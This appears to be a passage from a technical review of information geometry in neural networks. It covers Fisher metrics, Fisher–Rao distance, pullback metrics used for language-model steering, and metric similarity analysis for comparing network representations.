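The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions p and q is zero only when they are identical, but it is not a true distance because it depends on their order. With two outcomes, the divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.99, 0.01) is 1.61, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.64. This asymmetry disappears when p and q are very close.

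Suppose that p depends on some parameters θ, and that θ changes by a small amount δ. The first-order change in the divergence is minus the sum of the changes in the probabilities, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. The first term that survives is quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,\qquad F=\sum_i p_i\,(\nabla_\theta\log p_i)(\nabla_\theta\log p_i)^\top.$$

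F is the Fisher information matrix. It also limits how precisely anyone can estimate θ from samples, so a step δ with a small δᵀFδ is hard to detect by observing outcomes.

Most classifiers and language models compute their probabilities from logits, one unrestricted number per outcome, with the softmax function $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the logits z are the parameters, the Fisher information matrix is

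$$H=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top.$$

For a vector u of changes to the logits, uᵀHu is the variance of those changes when outcomes occur with probabilities p. Adding the same number to every logit gives a variance of zero, and it doesn't change the probabilities.

With two outcomes, only the difference between the logits matters, and H reduces to the single number p(1 − p). Suppose this difference rises by 0.1. At p = 0.5, the KL divergence is ½ × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00125. At p = 0.99, it is ½ × 0.0099 × 0.01, or about 0.00005. The same change in the logits therefore produces a KL divergence about 25 times smaller when the network is already confident.

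A Riemannian metric assigns a matrix like F to every point of a space and defines the length of a small step δ as $\sqrt{\delta^\top F\delta}$. The two logit steps above have lengths 0.05 and 0.01. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its steps, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them, called a geodesic. If F were the identity matrix everywhere, these lengths and distances would be the ordinary Euclidean ones.

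The same metric takes a different form if the coordinates are probabilities instead of logits. The squared length of a small step is then

$$\sum_i \frac{dp_i^2}{p_i}.$$

A change of one percentage point therefore counts for more when the outcome is rare.

### Why this metric and not another

The argument for measuring a step with Fisher information, rather than with the plain sum of squared changes $\sum_i dp_i^2$, comes from a theorem by the statistician Chentsov. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) states that Fisher information gives the only Riemannian metric, up to a constant factor, that is invariant under all sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the parameters.

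For example, take a forecast that gives rain a probability p. Now toss a fair coin as well, and replace the outcome "rain" by "rain and heads" and "rain and tails". The coin has nothing to do with the forecast, so forgetting it loses nothing, and a step from one forecast to another should keep its length. Under the Fisher metric it does. Rain contributed dp²/p to the squared length, and the two new outcomes together contribute

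$$2\times\frac{(dp/2)^2}{p/2}=\frac{dp^2}{p}.$$

Under the plain sum of squares, the contribution of rain falls by half.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) sketches the proof, which uses little more than such splits. At a uniform distribution, relabelling the outcomes must not change a step's length, so the squared length must be a constant times $\sum_i dp_i^2$. Splitting every outcome into the same number of equal parts relates the constants for different numbers of outcomes. Splitting outcomes into different numbers of parts then extends the rule to other distributions. For example, splitting the second outcome of (1/3, 2/3) into halves gives a uniform distribution over three outcomes. A step of (ε, −ε) becomes (ε, −ε/2, −ε/2), whose length the uniform case already gives. The same method works for all rational probabilities,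 and continuity extends the result to the rest.

*The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) points out that Chentsov's original result applies when the number of outcomes is finite and every outcome has a positive probability. Softmax outputs meet both conditions. But the theorem does not show that this invariance is desirable. The Fisher metric ignores what the outcomes mean, so moving probability from "cat" to "kitten" counts as the same distance as moving it from "cat" to "carburettor", if the probabilities are the same. A researcher who wants the meanings to count needs another geometry, such as one based on the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the outcomes are.

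### The distance between two distributions

For distributions over a finite set of outcomes, the shortest path has a simple formula. Represent each distribution by the square roots of its probabilities, $y_i=\sqrt{p_i}$. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, so y lies on a sphere of radius 1. A small change in p moves y by $dy_i=dp_i/(2\sqrt{p_i})$, and therefore

$$\sum_i\frac{dp_i^2}{p_i}=4\sum_i dy_i^2.$$

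Fisher lengths are thus twice the ordinary lengths on the sphere. The shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc of a great circle, and its length is the angle between them, whose cosine is their inner product. Doubling the angle gives the Fisher–Rao distance:

$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}.$$

*IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing a classifier's output for an input with a typical output for each class. Some papers leave out the factor of 2, which only changes the unit.

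Unlike KL divergence, the Fisher–Rao distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. It also has a maximum of π, which it approaches as two distributions stop sharing likely outcomes. Moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 covers a distance of 1.37, and moving from 0.99 to certainty adds only 0.20. In logits, the first move is 4.6 and the second is infinite.

The formula lets the path pass through any distribution. A particular network may be able to produce only some distributions, so the shortest path through its own outputs can be longer. A researcher therefore has to choose between the distance the formula gives directly and the distance along outputs the network can produce, which usually requires a numerical search.

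### Carrying the metric back through the network

So far the metric applies only to the output. To extend it to an earlier layer, let h be that layer's activation vector, and let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to h. A small step δh changes the logits by about J δh. Substituting this into the expression for KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12(J\,\delta h)^\top H\,(J\,\delta h)=\tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h,\qquad G=J^\top HJ.$$

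G is the pullback metric, which measures a step in the hidden layer by how much it changes the output distribution. It can be computed one layer at a time. If $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of layer ℓ + 1 with respect to layer ℓ, then $G_\ell=J_\ell^\top G_{\ell+1}J_\ell$, so the computation runs backwards through the network, much as it does for gradients in training.

Network A from the stretched-square example can illustrate this. Its two units copy the two coordinates of the input. Suppose that a two-outcome output follows, with the sum of the two units as its logit. At the input (1, −1) the logit is 0 and p is 0.5. The Jacobian is the row (1, 1), and

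$$G=0.25\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the first unit by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.00125, as before. If the second unit is lowered by 0.1 at the same time, the logit stays at 0, so the KL divergence is zero.

G is not strictly a Riemannian metric, because a Riemannian metric must give every nonzero step a positive length. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022) notes that a pullback always fails this condition when the earlier space has more dimensions than the later one. For a classifier with ten classes, G has at most nine independent directions of positive length, because adding a constant to all ten logits doesn't change the output probabilities. If the hidden layer has 512 units, at least 503 independent directions have length zero at every point. Two different hidden states can therefore be at distance zero from each other.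 This is useful when their differences are irrelevant to the output, but it also means that G contains no information about those differences.

### Hidden layers have no Fisher information of their own

A researcher comparing hidden layers might prefer to measure steps there instead of at the output. But Fisher information requires a probability distribution, and an ordinary hidden layer produces a single activation vector for each input. Placing all the probability on that vector doesn't help, because two inputs with even slightly different activation vectors would then have no outcome in common, and the KL divergence between their distributions would be infinite.

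The standard remedy is to assume some noise. Suppose that the layer's activation for an input x is h(x) plus Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ. If two inputs have activation vectors that differ by Δh, the KL divergence between their distributions is exactly ½ Δhᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δh. With J now standing for the Jacobian of the hidden layer with respect to the input, the Fisher metric on inputs is

$$J^\top\Sigma^{-1}J,\qquad\text{which becomes}\qquad\frac{1}{\sigma^2}J^\top J$$

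when every unit has independent noise of the same variance σ². Apart from the constant, this is the ordinary Euclidean pullback. It measures a step in the input by the straight-line distance that the activation vector moves. Under this assumption, then, a Fisher metric on a hidden layer gives the same relative lengths as a method that never mentions probability.

The metric depends on the choice of noise. In the same example, the first unit is three times as active in network B as in A. With equal noise on every unit, a step in the first input coordinate is therefore three times as long in B. If the noise on B's first unit also had three times the standard deviation, the two networks would have the same metric. An experimenter can estimate the noise in a brain by showing the same stimulus repeatedly, but a deterministic network has no noise to estimate, so the researcher has to assume some.

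### What happens when the hidden coordinates change

Comparing networks A and B also shows which of these metrics depends on how a network arranges its hidden layer. Suppose, as before, that B's next layer compensates for the stretch, so the two networks have the same outputs. Raising the first input coordinate by 0.1 raises A's first unit by 0.1 and B's by 0.3. In both networks, the logit rises by 0.1 and the KL divergence at p = 0.5 is 0.00125.

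The same holds for any invertible linear map T. If the new activations are h′ = Th and the next layer undoes the map, the Jacobian of the logits becomes JT⁻¹, so that

$$G'=T^{-\top}G\,T^{-1},\qquad (T\,\delta h)^\top G'\,(T\,\delta h)=\delta h^\top G\,\delta h.$$

Every step keeps its length, but the matrix G changes. In the example, its nonzero eigenvalue is 0.5 for A and about 0.28 for B. Comparing two networks by the eigenvalues or entries of G in their own hidden coordinates would be a mistake, since these can differ even when all corresponding lengths agree.

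The Euclidean pullback from the hidden layer to the input, however, can change under T. The Jacobian J becomes TJ, so JᵀJ becomes JᵀTᵀTJ. The two are equal for every J only if T is a rotation or reflection. Networks A and B have identical outputs, but JᵀJ is the identity matrix for A and has 9 and 1 on its diagonal for B.

This difference arises because the researcher does not transform JᵀJ when the coordinates change. The method places a new identity matrix on each network's hidden layer, in whatever units that network uses. Chentsov's theorem does not explain the difference. As *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* points out, every Riemannian metric gives the same lengths after a change of coordinates if one transforms the metric along with them. A Euclidean metric on the logits, pulled back to the hidden layer, would preserve lengths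 just as well as the Fisher metric does.

The limit that Kornblith's group proved for measures with this invariance does not apply to G, because those measures use only the two activation matrices, whereas G also depends on the later layers. However, when the Fisher metric is pulled back all the way to the input, it depends only on the function from inputs to outputs. Any two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same metric at the input, even if their hidden layers differ.

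### Inputs, hidden activations or outputs

A network has no single correct Riemannian metric, as *Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems* (2026) notes. A researcher must choose which space to give the metric and where in the network to measure the steps.

Networks are easiest to compare when the metric is placed on the inputs. Both networks receive the same inputs, so their matrices at a given input share coordinates and need no alignment. One can measure a small input step by the change it causes in the output, using Fisher information, or in a hidden layer, using JᵀJ. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) uses the hidden-layer metric to study how a layer encodes variables such as the position and orientation of an object in an image. Metric similarity analysis, a method for comparing networks by how they stretch their inputs,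 also works with metrics of this kind.

A metric on the hidden activations instead measures how much a change to a hidden state affects the output. It is useful for intervening on one network, but harder to use for comparing two networks, because their units do not correspond.

At the output, one can apply the Fisher–Rao formula directly to the distributions that a network produces for different inputs, without using Jacobians. This works for distant inputs as well as nearby ones. Two networks with different sets of outcomes can still be compared if one uses only their tables of distances between inputs. Studies of language models have used such tables to test whether models agree more in their outputs than in their activations.

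### Computing lengths without the full matrix

In a large language model, G is too expensive to write down. A hidden state of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, and the vocabulary has on the order of 100,000 tokens, so the Jacobian of the logits at a single hidden state would have hundreds of millions of entries. Fortunately, most uses of G require only its product with a vector v, which takes three steps:

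$$u=Jv,\qquad s=Hu=p\odot\Big(u-\sum_i p_iu_i\Big),\qquad Gv=J^\top s.$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The first step is a Jacobian-vector product, which software can compute in one forward pass without forming J. Software can also approximate it by running the later layers on two slightly different hidden states and dividing the difference between the results by the size of the change. The last step is a backward pass, as in training. The first step is enough to find just the length of v, because vᵀGv is the variance of u under the probabilities p.

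*Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate the metric from KL divergences, without a Jacobian. Each diagonal entry is approximately 2/ε² times the divergence produced by moving one coordinate by a small amount ε. For each off-diagonal entry, two coordinates are moved together, the divergences for the two separate moves are subtracted from the result, and the difference is divided by ε². In the paper's tests, the estimates were accurate across most of the space, but where the output distribution changed abruptly, the estimated matrix sometimes had a negative determinant, which a metric cannot have.

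Some applications also need to solve an equation Gv = q, for example to find the shortest step, as measured by G, that produces a chosen effect. If G is singular, there may be no solution, and if it is nearly singular, small errors can change the solution enormously. Damping replaces G with G + αI, where α is a small positive number, so that a step in any direction has positive length. Iterative solvers such as the conjugate gradient method then approach the solution by repeatedly multiplying this matrix by vectors. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) uses about 20 iterations at the last layer of a language model. With 4,096 units and 100,000 tokens, this takes roughly 200 times fewer operations than forming and inverting the matrix.

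Damping reintroduces some dependence on coordinates. The term αI adds the same penalty to every direction in the network's own units, much as the assumption of equal noise does. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets α to the median positive eigenvalue of G, so multiplying all activations by the same number gives an equivalent solution. An unequal stretch, such as network B's, would still change the solution.

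### From Euclidean outputs to Fisher information

This construction developed gradually. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) placed a Fisher metric on a network's output and used it to define metrics on the network's weights, to improve training. In *Principles of Riemannian Geometry in Neural Networks*, Hauser and Ray (2017) studied the geometry of the data instead. They treated each layer as a new coordinate system for the same set of inputs and pulled a metric back layer by layer with the chain rule. Their method did not depend on probability. They started with a Euclidean metric on the last hidden layer before the softmax, and argued that a trained classifier arranges this layer so that straight-line distances separate the classes.

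Arvanitidis and colleagues started from Fisher information instead of a Euclidean metric. They studied variational autoencoders, which learn to generate data from a short list of numbers called latent variables. Different latent coordinates can describe the data equally well, so straight lines between latent points have no fixed meaning, but shortest paths under a pullback metric do. Earlier work covered models with Gaussian outputs. By measuring steps with KL divergence, they extended the idea to other distributions, such as those over categories or directions. In a model of a person walking, the shortest path between two latent points passed through plausible poses, while the straight line produced an implausible motion. This result depends on the model becoming uncertain away from its training data. Otherwise, the shortest path may cross regions with no training examples.

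Park and colleagues applied the geometry to the last layer of language models and of CLIP models, which match images to text. They wanted to steer the models, which means changing a model's activations as it runs so that its output changes in a chosen way. The usual method adds a fixed vector to the activations. When they used it to make Gemma-3-4B prefer third-person verbs ("maintains" over "maintain"), some probability shifted to unrelated tokens such as "to". They proved that the way to reach a given value of a linear probe while changing the output distribution as little as possible in KL divergence is to follow a curved path in activation space. In experiments on both kinds of model, the curved path preserved unrelated predictions better than the straight path of the usual method.

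Their work also shows that a metric alone does not determine which path to take between two points. Along a straight line between two activation vectors, the outcomes that both distributions favour become more probable. Halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog", a CLIP model gave more probability to a picture of a black-and-white dog than it did at either end. Averaging the two distributions instead keeps the outcomes that either one favours. Information geometers call both paths geodesics, but neither is in general the shortest under Fisher information.

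Park and colleagues left the intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, to future work. Wang and colleagues studied these layers using G = JᵀHJ. Their J stops at the model's final activation vector, and their H is the covariance of the weight vectors that turn this vector into logits, but the resulting G is the same. They computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 768-dimensional hidden states. At every layer they studied, the closest multiple of the identity matrix differed from G by more than 97% of G's size. The effective number of directions that matter to the output rose from about 18 at the third layer to 131 at the eleventh. Most small changes to a hidden state therefore have very little effect on the next token, but Euclidean distance gives them the same weight as changes that matter.

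To see whether this improves steering, Wang and colleagues compared G with the identity matrix in an otherwise unchanged procedure. They steered verbs towards three grammatical forms and measured the unwanted change in KL divergence among unrelated tokens. In the median case, the identity matrix caused 1.30 times as much unwanted change as G on GPT-2 Small. At the early and middle layers of two larger models, the ratio was 1.79 for Llama-3-8B and 2.45 for Qwen3-8B, but the difference was no longer significant at the deepest layer tested in each. Some advantage is unsurprising because G comes from the same KL divergence that the test uses. The experiments show that the advantage persists at realistic step sizes, where the quadratic approximation is no longer exact. They tested only the effects of changing one network's activations, not whether G is a good basis for comparing two networks.

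### Distances near a decision boundary

In the two-outcome example, the factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, the boundary where the classifier switches from one answer to the other. This suggests that a classifier should stretch its space most there. Kuntz, Plehn and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification*, using networks that sort jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator. They compressed the 64 numbers a trained network uses to describe each jet into two, so each jet became a point in a plane. A classifier then used the two numbers to predict whether a quark or a gluon had produced the jet. The Fisher metric on the plane was largest along the boundary between the two classes and small inside each class.

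They traced individual paths in a simpler case, a classifier that separates artificial versions of the digits 1 and 7, which differ only in the length of the top line and the angle of the vertical line. Where a path crossed the boundary between the two classes, its Fisher–Rao length grew much faster than its Euclidean length. A path that stayed within one class had a Fisher–Rao length well below its Euclidean length, since the classifier's output barely changed.

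The size of the metric at a point depends on the coordinates of the plane, as Kuntz and colleagues acknowledge. Spreading out the region around the boundary would lower the metric's peak there. The total length of a path across the boundary does not depend on the coordinates. Any path on which p rises from 0.01 to 0.99 has a Fisher–Rao length of at least 2.74, however wide or narrow the boundary region looks. In a two-class problem, movement parallel to the boundary has zero length because it leaves p unchanged.

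With three classes, the distances also reflect which classes the network separates most easily. Kuntz and colleagues computed them between typical jets from top quarks, from Z bosons, and from lighter quarks or gluons:

| Pair of classes | Fisher–Rao distance |
|---|---|
| top quark and Z boson | 3.0 |
| top quark and light quark or gluon | 3.0 |
| Z boson and light quark or gluon | 2.4 |

The first two distances are close to π, the maximum, which is the distance between two outputs with no class in common. Near this maximum, the Fisher–Rao distance can no longer show which pair of jets differs more in physical structure. A Wasserstein distance computed from the jets themselves distinguished the two pairs, and was largest between top quarks and light quarks or gluons.

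Stretching near a boundary can also appear without Fisher information. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) found it using the Euclidean pullback from a hidden layer, in a network that classified points on a circle. A hidden layer can therefore exaggerate the differences that matter to the task before the softmax adds its own factor of p(1 − p).

Kuntz and colleagues also report that the plane looked different each time they trained the three-class network. Even the angles between the boundaries changed, but the Fisher geometry stayed the same. Comparing these networks by straight-line distances in the plane would have understated how similarly they separated the jets.

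## Can networks be compared by how they stretch their inputs?

Two networks that receive the same inputs have pullback metrics on the same input space, so a researcher can compare the metrics without aligning the networks' units. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) introduces a similarity measure based on this comparison, metric similarity analysis (MSA).

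### From two metrics to one score

MSA starts from a manifold of inputs, meaning a smooth family that a few coordinates describe, such as images of one object at every position and orientation. If there are m coordinates, the Jacobian J of a hidden layer with respect to them has m columns, and the metric G = JᵀJ is an m × m matrix however many units the layer has. At each input p, the researcher computes this matrix for both networks and solves the generalised eigenvalue problem

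$$G_1(p)\,v=\lambda\,G_2(p)\,v.$$

The solutions v are m directions that are perpendicular to one another under both metrics. Each λ is the ratio of the squared lengths that the two networks give to a step in that direction. The largest and smallest ratios determine the spectral ratio distance at p, and MSA averages this distance over the manifold, whose total volume is V:

$$d_{\mathrm{SR}}=1-\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}},\qquad d_{\mathrm{MSA}}=\frac1V\int d_{\mathrm{SR}}\big(G_1(p),G_2(p)\big)\,dV(p).$$

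The MSA similarity is 1 minus this distance.

Suppose the inputs in the stretched-square example are all points of the square instead of only its corners. Network A's metric is the identity matrix and network B's has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so the generalised eigenvalues are 9 and 1 at every input, and the MSA distance is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Network B makes a step along the first axis three times as long as an equal step along the second, whereas network A keeps the two steps equal in length.

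Unlike 1 − CKA, the MSA distance obeys the triangle inequality. When one goes from network 1 to network 3 through network 2, the length ratios at most multiply, so the similarity of 1 and 3 at any input is at least the product of the other two similarities, $s_{13}\ge s_{12}s_{23}$. Since $(1-s_{12})(1-s_{23})$ cannot be negative, it follows that

$$1-s_{13}\;\le\;1-s_{12}s_{23}\;\le\;(1-s_{12})+(1-s_{23}).$$

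The network that stretches the first axis one and a half times violated the triangle inequality under CKA. Under MSA the inequality holds, because this network is 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B, while A and B are 2/3 apart. Averaging over inputs preserves the inequality. But MSA is only a pseudodistance, because two different metrics are at distance zero whenever one is a multiple of the other.

The same scheme would work with other distances between matrices. The table compares network A's metric with those of network B, which triples the first axis, and a third network, which triples both axes.

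| Distance between metrics | Formula | First axis tripled | Both axes tripled | Independent of input coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral ratio | $1-\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}}$ | 0.67 | 0 | yes |
| Hilbert | $\log(\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min})$ | 2.20 | 0 | yes |
| Affine-invariant | $\sqrt{\sum_i(\log\lambda_i)^2}$ | 2.20 | 3.11 | yes |
| Log-Euclidean | $\lVert\log G_1-\log G_2\rVert_F$ | 2.20 | 3.11 | no |
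| Frobenius | $\lVert G_1-G_2\rVert_F$ | 8 | 11.3 | no |

The spectral ratio is the Hilbert distance squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Both use only the largest and smallest eigenvalues, so with many input coordinates they give the same value whether the networks differ in one direction or in half of them. The affine-invariant distance uses all the eigenvalues and also reflects differences in overall scale.

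### Which changes leave the score the same

Rotating a hidden layer or adding a constant to its activations leaves JᵀJ unchanged. The two layers can be rotated independently and can have different numbers of units. Changing the coordinates of the inputs turns each metric G into KᵀGK, with the same matrix K for both networks. This changes the eigenvectors but not the eigenvalues, which are the same whether orientation is measured in degrees or radians. The average still depends on which inputs the researcher includes and how much volume each region of the manifold receives.

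Stretching the hidden layer more in some directions than in others changes the MSA score, even if the next layer undoes the stretch and the outputs agree, as with networks A and B. The same is true of CKA and Procrustes distance. Unlike those two measures, MSA is unaffected by bending a representation without stretching it, or by magnifying it equally in all directions at each input, even if the amount of magnification varies from input to input.

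### The plane and the Swiss roll

Rolling up a sheet of paper preserves its intrinsic geometry, which consists of the lengths and angles measured along the paper. It changes the sheet's extrinsic geometry, which includes the straight-line distances between points through the surrounding space. CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance are extrinsic because they use such straight-line distances or the corresponding inner products.

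Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared three surfaces in three-dimensional space on a grid of 101 by 101 points: a flat plane, a Swiss roll, and a plane with its edges fixed and its middle twisted and expanded. The roll was laid out so that equal steps in the inputs cover equal lengths along the spiral. Its metric therefore matches the flat plane's everywhere, and their MSA similarity is 1. Their Procrustes similarity is low because no rotation flattens a roll. The twisted plane is similar to the flat one under Procrustes, because most of its points stay near their original positions, but not under MSA.

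Warping the plane affects how far each small change in input moves the representation along the surface, but the surface stays flat. MSA compares metrics input by input, so two networks whose surfaces have exactly the same shape can still differ if they place the inputs differently on those surfaces.

An exact calculation shows how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. Take a flat sheet of length 2πk and roll it k times around a cylinder of radius 1. The MSA distance between the sheet and the cylinder is zero for every k. The Procrustes cosine is

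$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{k^2\pi^2+1}},$$

which is 0.61 for one turn and 0.13 for five. But from the second turn on, the sheet overlaps itself on the cylinder, so that different inputs have identical activations and no later layer can tell them apart. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino acknowledge the overlap and note that a tight Swiss roll would avoid it. Even then, a linear readout could recover an input's position from the flat sheet but not from the roll. The low Procrustes similarity therefore reflects a real difference in what the next layer can easily compute.

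The MSA distance can also be large between two representations that nearly coincide. Suppose a network replaces the first coordinate $x_1$ with $x_1+0.01\sin(100x_1)$ and copies the second. No point moves by more than 0.01, so CKA and Procrustes scores against network A are almost perfect. But the slope varies between 0 and 2, and the MSA distance from A is about 0.5, compared with 0.67 for a threefold stretch. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino construct a similar example in which the Procrustes distance approaches 0 while the MSA distance approaches 1.

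Such ripples matter in a study of sensitivity to tiny changes in the input, but they are closer to noise in a study of which objects a network distinguishes. They also affect estimation. The error in MSA is provably small if a researcher approximates the networks by functions with nearly the same derivatives, but approximating the activations well is not enough.

### A link to CKA with narrow kernels

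CKA with an RBF kernel lies between the extrinsic measures and MSA. As the kernel narrows, only very close pairs of inputs contribute to the score, and for these the squared distance between activation vectors is approximately δᵀGδ, where δ is the step from one input to the other. The product of the two networks' kernels is then a Gaussian function of δ, whose integral depends on the determinant of the average metric $\bar G=\tfrac12(G_1+G_2)$. With dense sampling, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that CKA approaches

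$$\frac{\int\det(\bar G)^{-1/2}\,dV}{\sqrt{\int\det(G_1)^{-1/2}\,dV\,\int\det(G_2)^{-1/2}\,dV}}.$$

Williams showed that this kind of CKA is equivalent to a centred RSA in which large distances level off, so the result also connects MSA to that form of RSA. For the stretched square, the limit is 0.77.

Averaging two metrics and taking a determinant loses information about direction. For example, suppose network A is compared with one network that triples the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a third, and with another that triples both. The limiting CKA is 0.6 in both comparisons, but the MSA distance is 0.89 in the first and 0 in the second. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino call such results paradoxical. But the example assumes the same kernel width for both networks. If the width is a fixed fraction of each network's median distance, as in the tests by Kornblith and colleagues, tripling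 both coordinates has no effect on CKA, and the two comparisons get different CKA scores.

### Rich and lazy learning

The clearest test of MSA uses networks trained in two ways to solve the same task. In rich learning, the hidden layer develops new features for the task. In lazy learning, the hidden layer stays close to its random starting state, and training mostly adjusts the next layer's weights. The size of the starting weights largely determines which kind of learning occurs.

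Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino divided a disk into equal sectors and trained networks to classify points by sector. Each network received a point's two coordinates through 100 input units and had 500 hidden units and one output per sector. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 for rich learning and 10 for lazy learning. They compared the networks using the Euclidean metric pulled back from the hidden layer, which equals a Fisher metric only when assuming equal noise on every unit.

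Procrustes, RSA and CKA with a nonlinear kernel all gave near-perfect similarity between rich and lazy networks, while MSA gave low similarity. Maps of the spectral ratio showed a large difference near the boundaries between sectors and a small one near their centres. Before training, the rich networks had an almost Euclidean metric, since a tanh unit with small weights is nearly linear. Training then stretched the space along the boundaries and drew points within a sector together. The lazy networks kept their random initial geometry, which differed more between random seeds than it changed during training.

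In a broader comparison, RSA and CCA gave intermediate similarity scores to pairs of networks with little in common, such as a trained and an untrained network, or a network trained on two sectors and one trained on five. MSA gave these pairs a similarity of about zero.

These results show that MSA spreads out scores that other measures crowd together near the top of their range, but not that it orders the networks better. Across the types of pairs compared, MSA ranked similarity in exactly the same order as Procrustes, RSA and nonlinear CKA (a Spearman correlation of 1). Its ranking differed only from those of CCA (0.74) and linear regression in both directions (0.80). RSA would therefore have been enough to find which networks are most alike. But without other pairs for comparison, a researcher would have wrongly concluded from a near-perfect RSA score that a rich and a lazy network represent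 the inputs in the same way.

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* supports the distinction. In that study, networks learned logical functions of continuous inputs. With rich learning, they first collapsed the inputs towards a few discrete values and then computed the logic. The resulting geometry carried over to inputs outside the training set, which did not happen with lazy learning. But this collapse makes the spectral ratio distance harder to use, because a collapsed direction has a length of nearly zero. If only one network collapses a direction, the distance is close to its maximum of 1, however well the networks agree elsewhere. If both collapse it completely, the ratio is 0/0 and the distance is undefined.

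### Two architectures on a memory task

The second experiment compared recurrent networks with state-space models, both of which carry a hidden state forward in time. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino showed each model two angles in sequence and trained it to reproduce them when signalled after a variable delay. Two angles describe a torus, the surface of a ring. Time was the third coordinate, so each metric, again a Euclidean pullback, was a 3 × 3 matrix. It described both how the model separated the angles and how fast its hidden state moved.

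The state-space models were chains of two blocks, designed to favour a memory that passes through a sequence of changing states over one that settles into a fixed state. MSA grouped models of the same architecture across random seeds and separated trained from untrained models. RSA separated the trained architectures, but by its measure a trained recurrent network was as similar to an untrained state-space model as to a trained one. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which fits linear dynamics to each model's activity and compares the fits, was even less sensitive to these differences.

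Here the rankings did differ. MSA had a rank correlation of 0.8 with both RSA and DSA, which correlated with each other at only 0.4. One would expect this of a measure that combines geometry with dynamics, but the rankings are based on very few comparisons because they cover only two architectures, each trained or untrained.

Unlike MSA, DSA and related methods treat two systems as equivalent if a continuous, reversible map carries the motion of one onto the motion of the other. Moving an oscillator from a flat plane onto a curved bowl preserves this equivalence but changes lengths, so MSA counts the two versions as different. The equivalence may be more useful for studying a memory held in a stable state, while lengths can carry extra information about a memory that depends on passing states.

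When the researchers compared each model with itself at different times, only the recurrent network kept a similar geometry throughout the delay. The state-space model retained information about the angles, but the geometry of its representation kept changing. Any method that compares the two models at a single moment would miss this difference.

### Fisher information in an image generator

Only one of the experiments, on Stable Diffusion XL, uses Fisher information from a probability distribution that the model itself defines. The model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Each prompt therefore gives a distribution of images, and the Fisher metric measures how much a small change to the prompt's embedding (the list of numbers that encodes the text) changes that distribution.

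The generalised eigenvalues then have a statistical meaning, because Fisher information limits how precisely a quantity can be estimated. The MSA similarity limits how much the two models' relative precision can vary between quantities. For example, if every unit of networks A and B had equal Gaussian noise, one could estimate the first input coordinate from B with one-ninth of the variance of an estimate from A, and the second equally well from either. The spectral ratio (1/3) and the geometric mean of the two eigenvalues (3) together give the range of these ratios of A's variance to B's, from 1 to 9.

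Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino interpolated between four text embeddings to form a two-dimensional manifold, and computed its Fisher metric at 20 points in the generation process. They repeated this for six guidance levels γ, from 1 (no guidance) to 8.5. Higher guidance usually makes images fit the prompt better but vary less. At each step, the guided model adds its prediction for the prompt, weighted by γ, to its prediction for an empty prompt, weighted by 1 − γ.

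As guidance increased, the geometry first moved away from that of the unguided model, then became more similar to it again, especially near the end of the process. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest that the point of greatest difference could help in choosing γ. However, the experiment did not relate the geometry to image quality, and there is no obvious reason why the best setting should be the one that differs most from no guidance. The experiment does show that the method is feasible for a large model, though it compared one model under different settings, not separately trained models.

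The same is true of the test on ResNet18, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. A separate network encoded three photographs as lists of numbers, and decoding mixtures of the three lists gave a curved, two-dimensional surface of images. The Euclidean pullback metrics of the classifier's layers changed progressively with depth. This agrees with what other measures find for successive layers, but the experiment didn't test whether MSA can tell two image classifiers apart.

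### Magnification near decision boundaries

The invariance to local magnification removes a feature of trained networks that other researchers consider important. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether networks learn on their own to enlarge the space near their decision boundaries. It measures the volume element $\sqrt{\det G}$, the factor by which a layer enlarges a small region of input space. This idea goes back to Amari and Wu, who around 2000 improved an older kind of classifier by enlarging the space near its decision boundary by hand.

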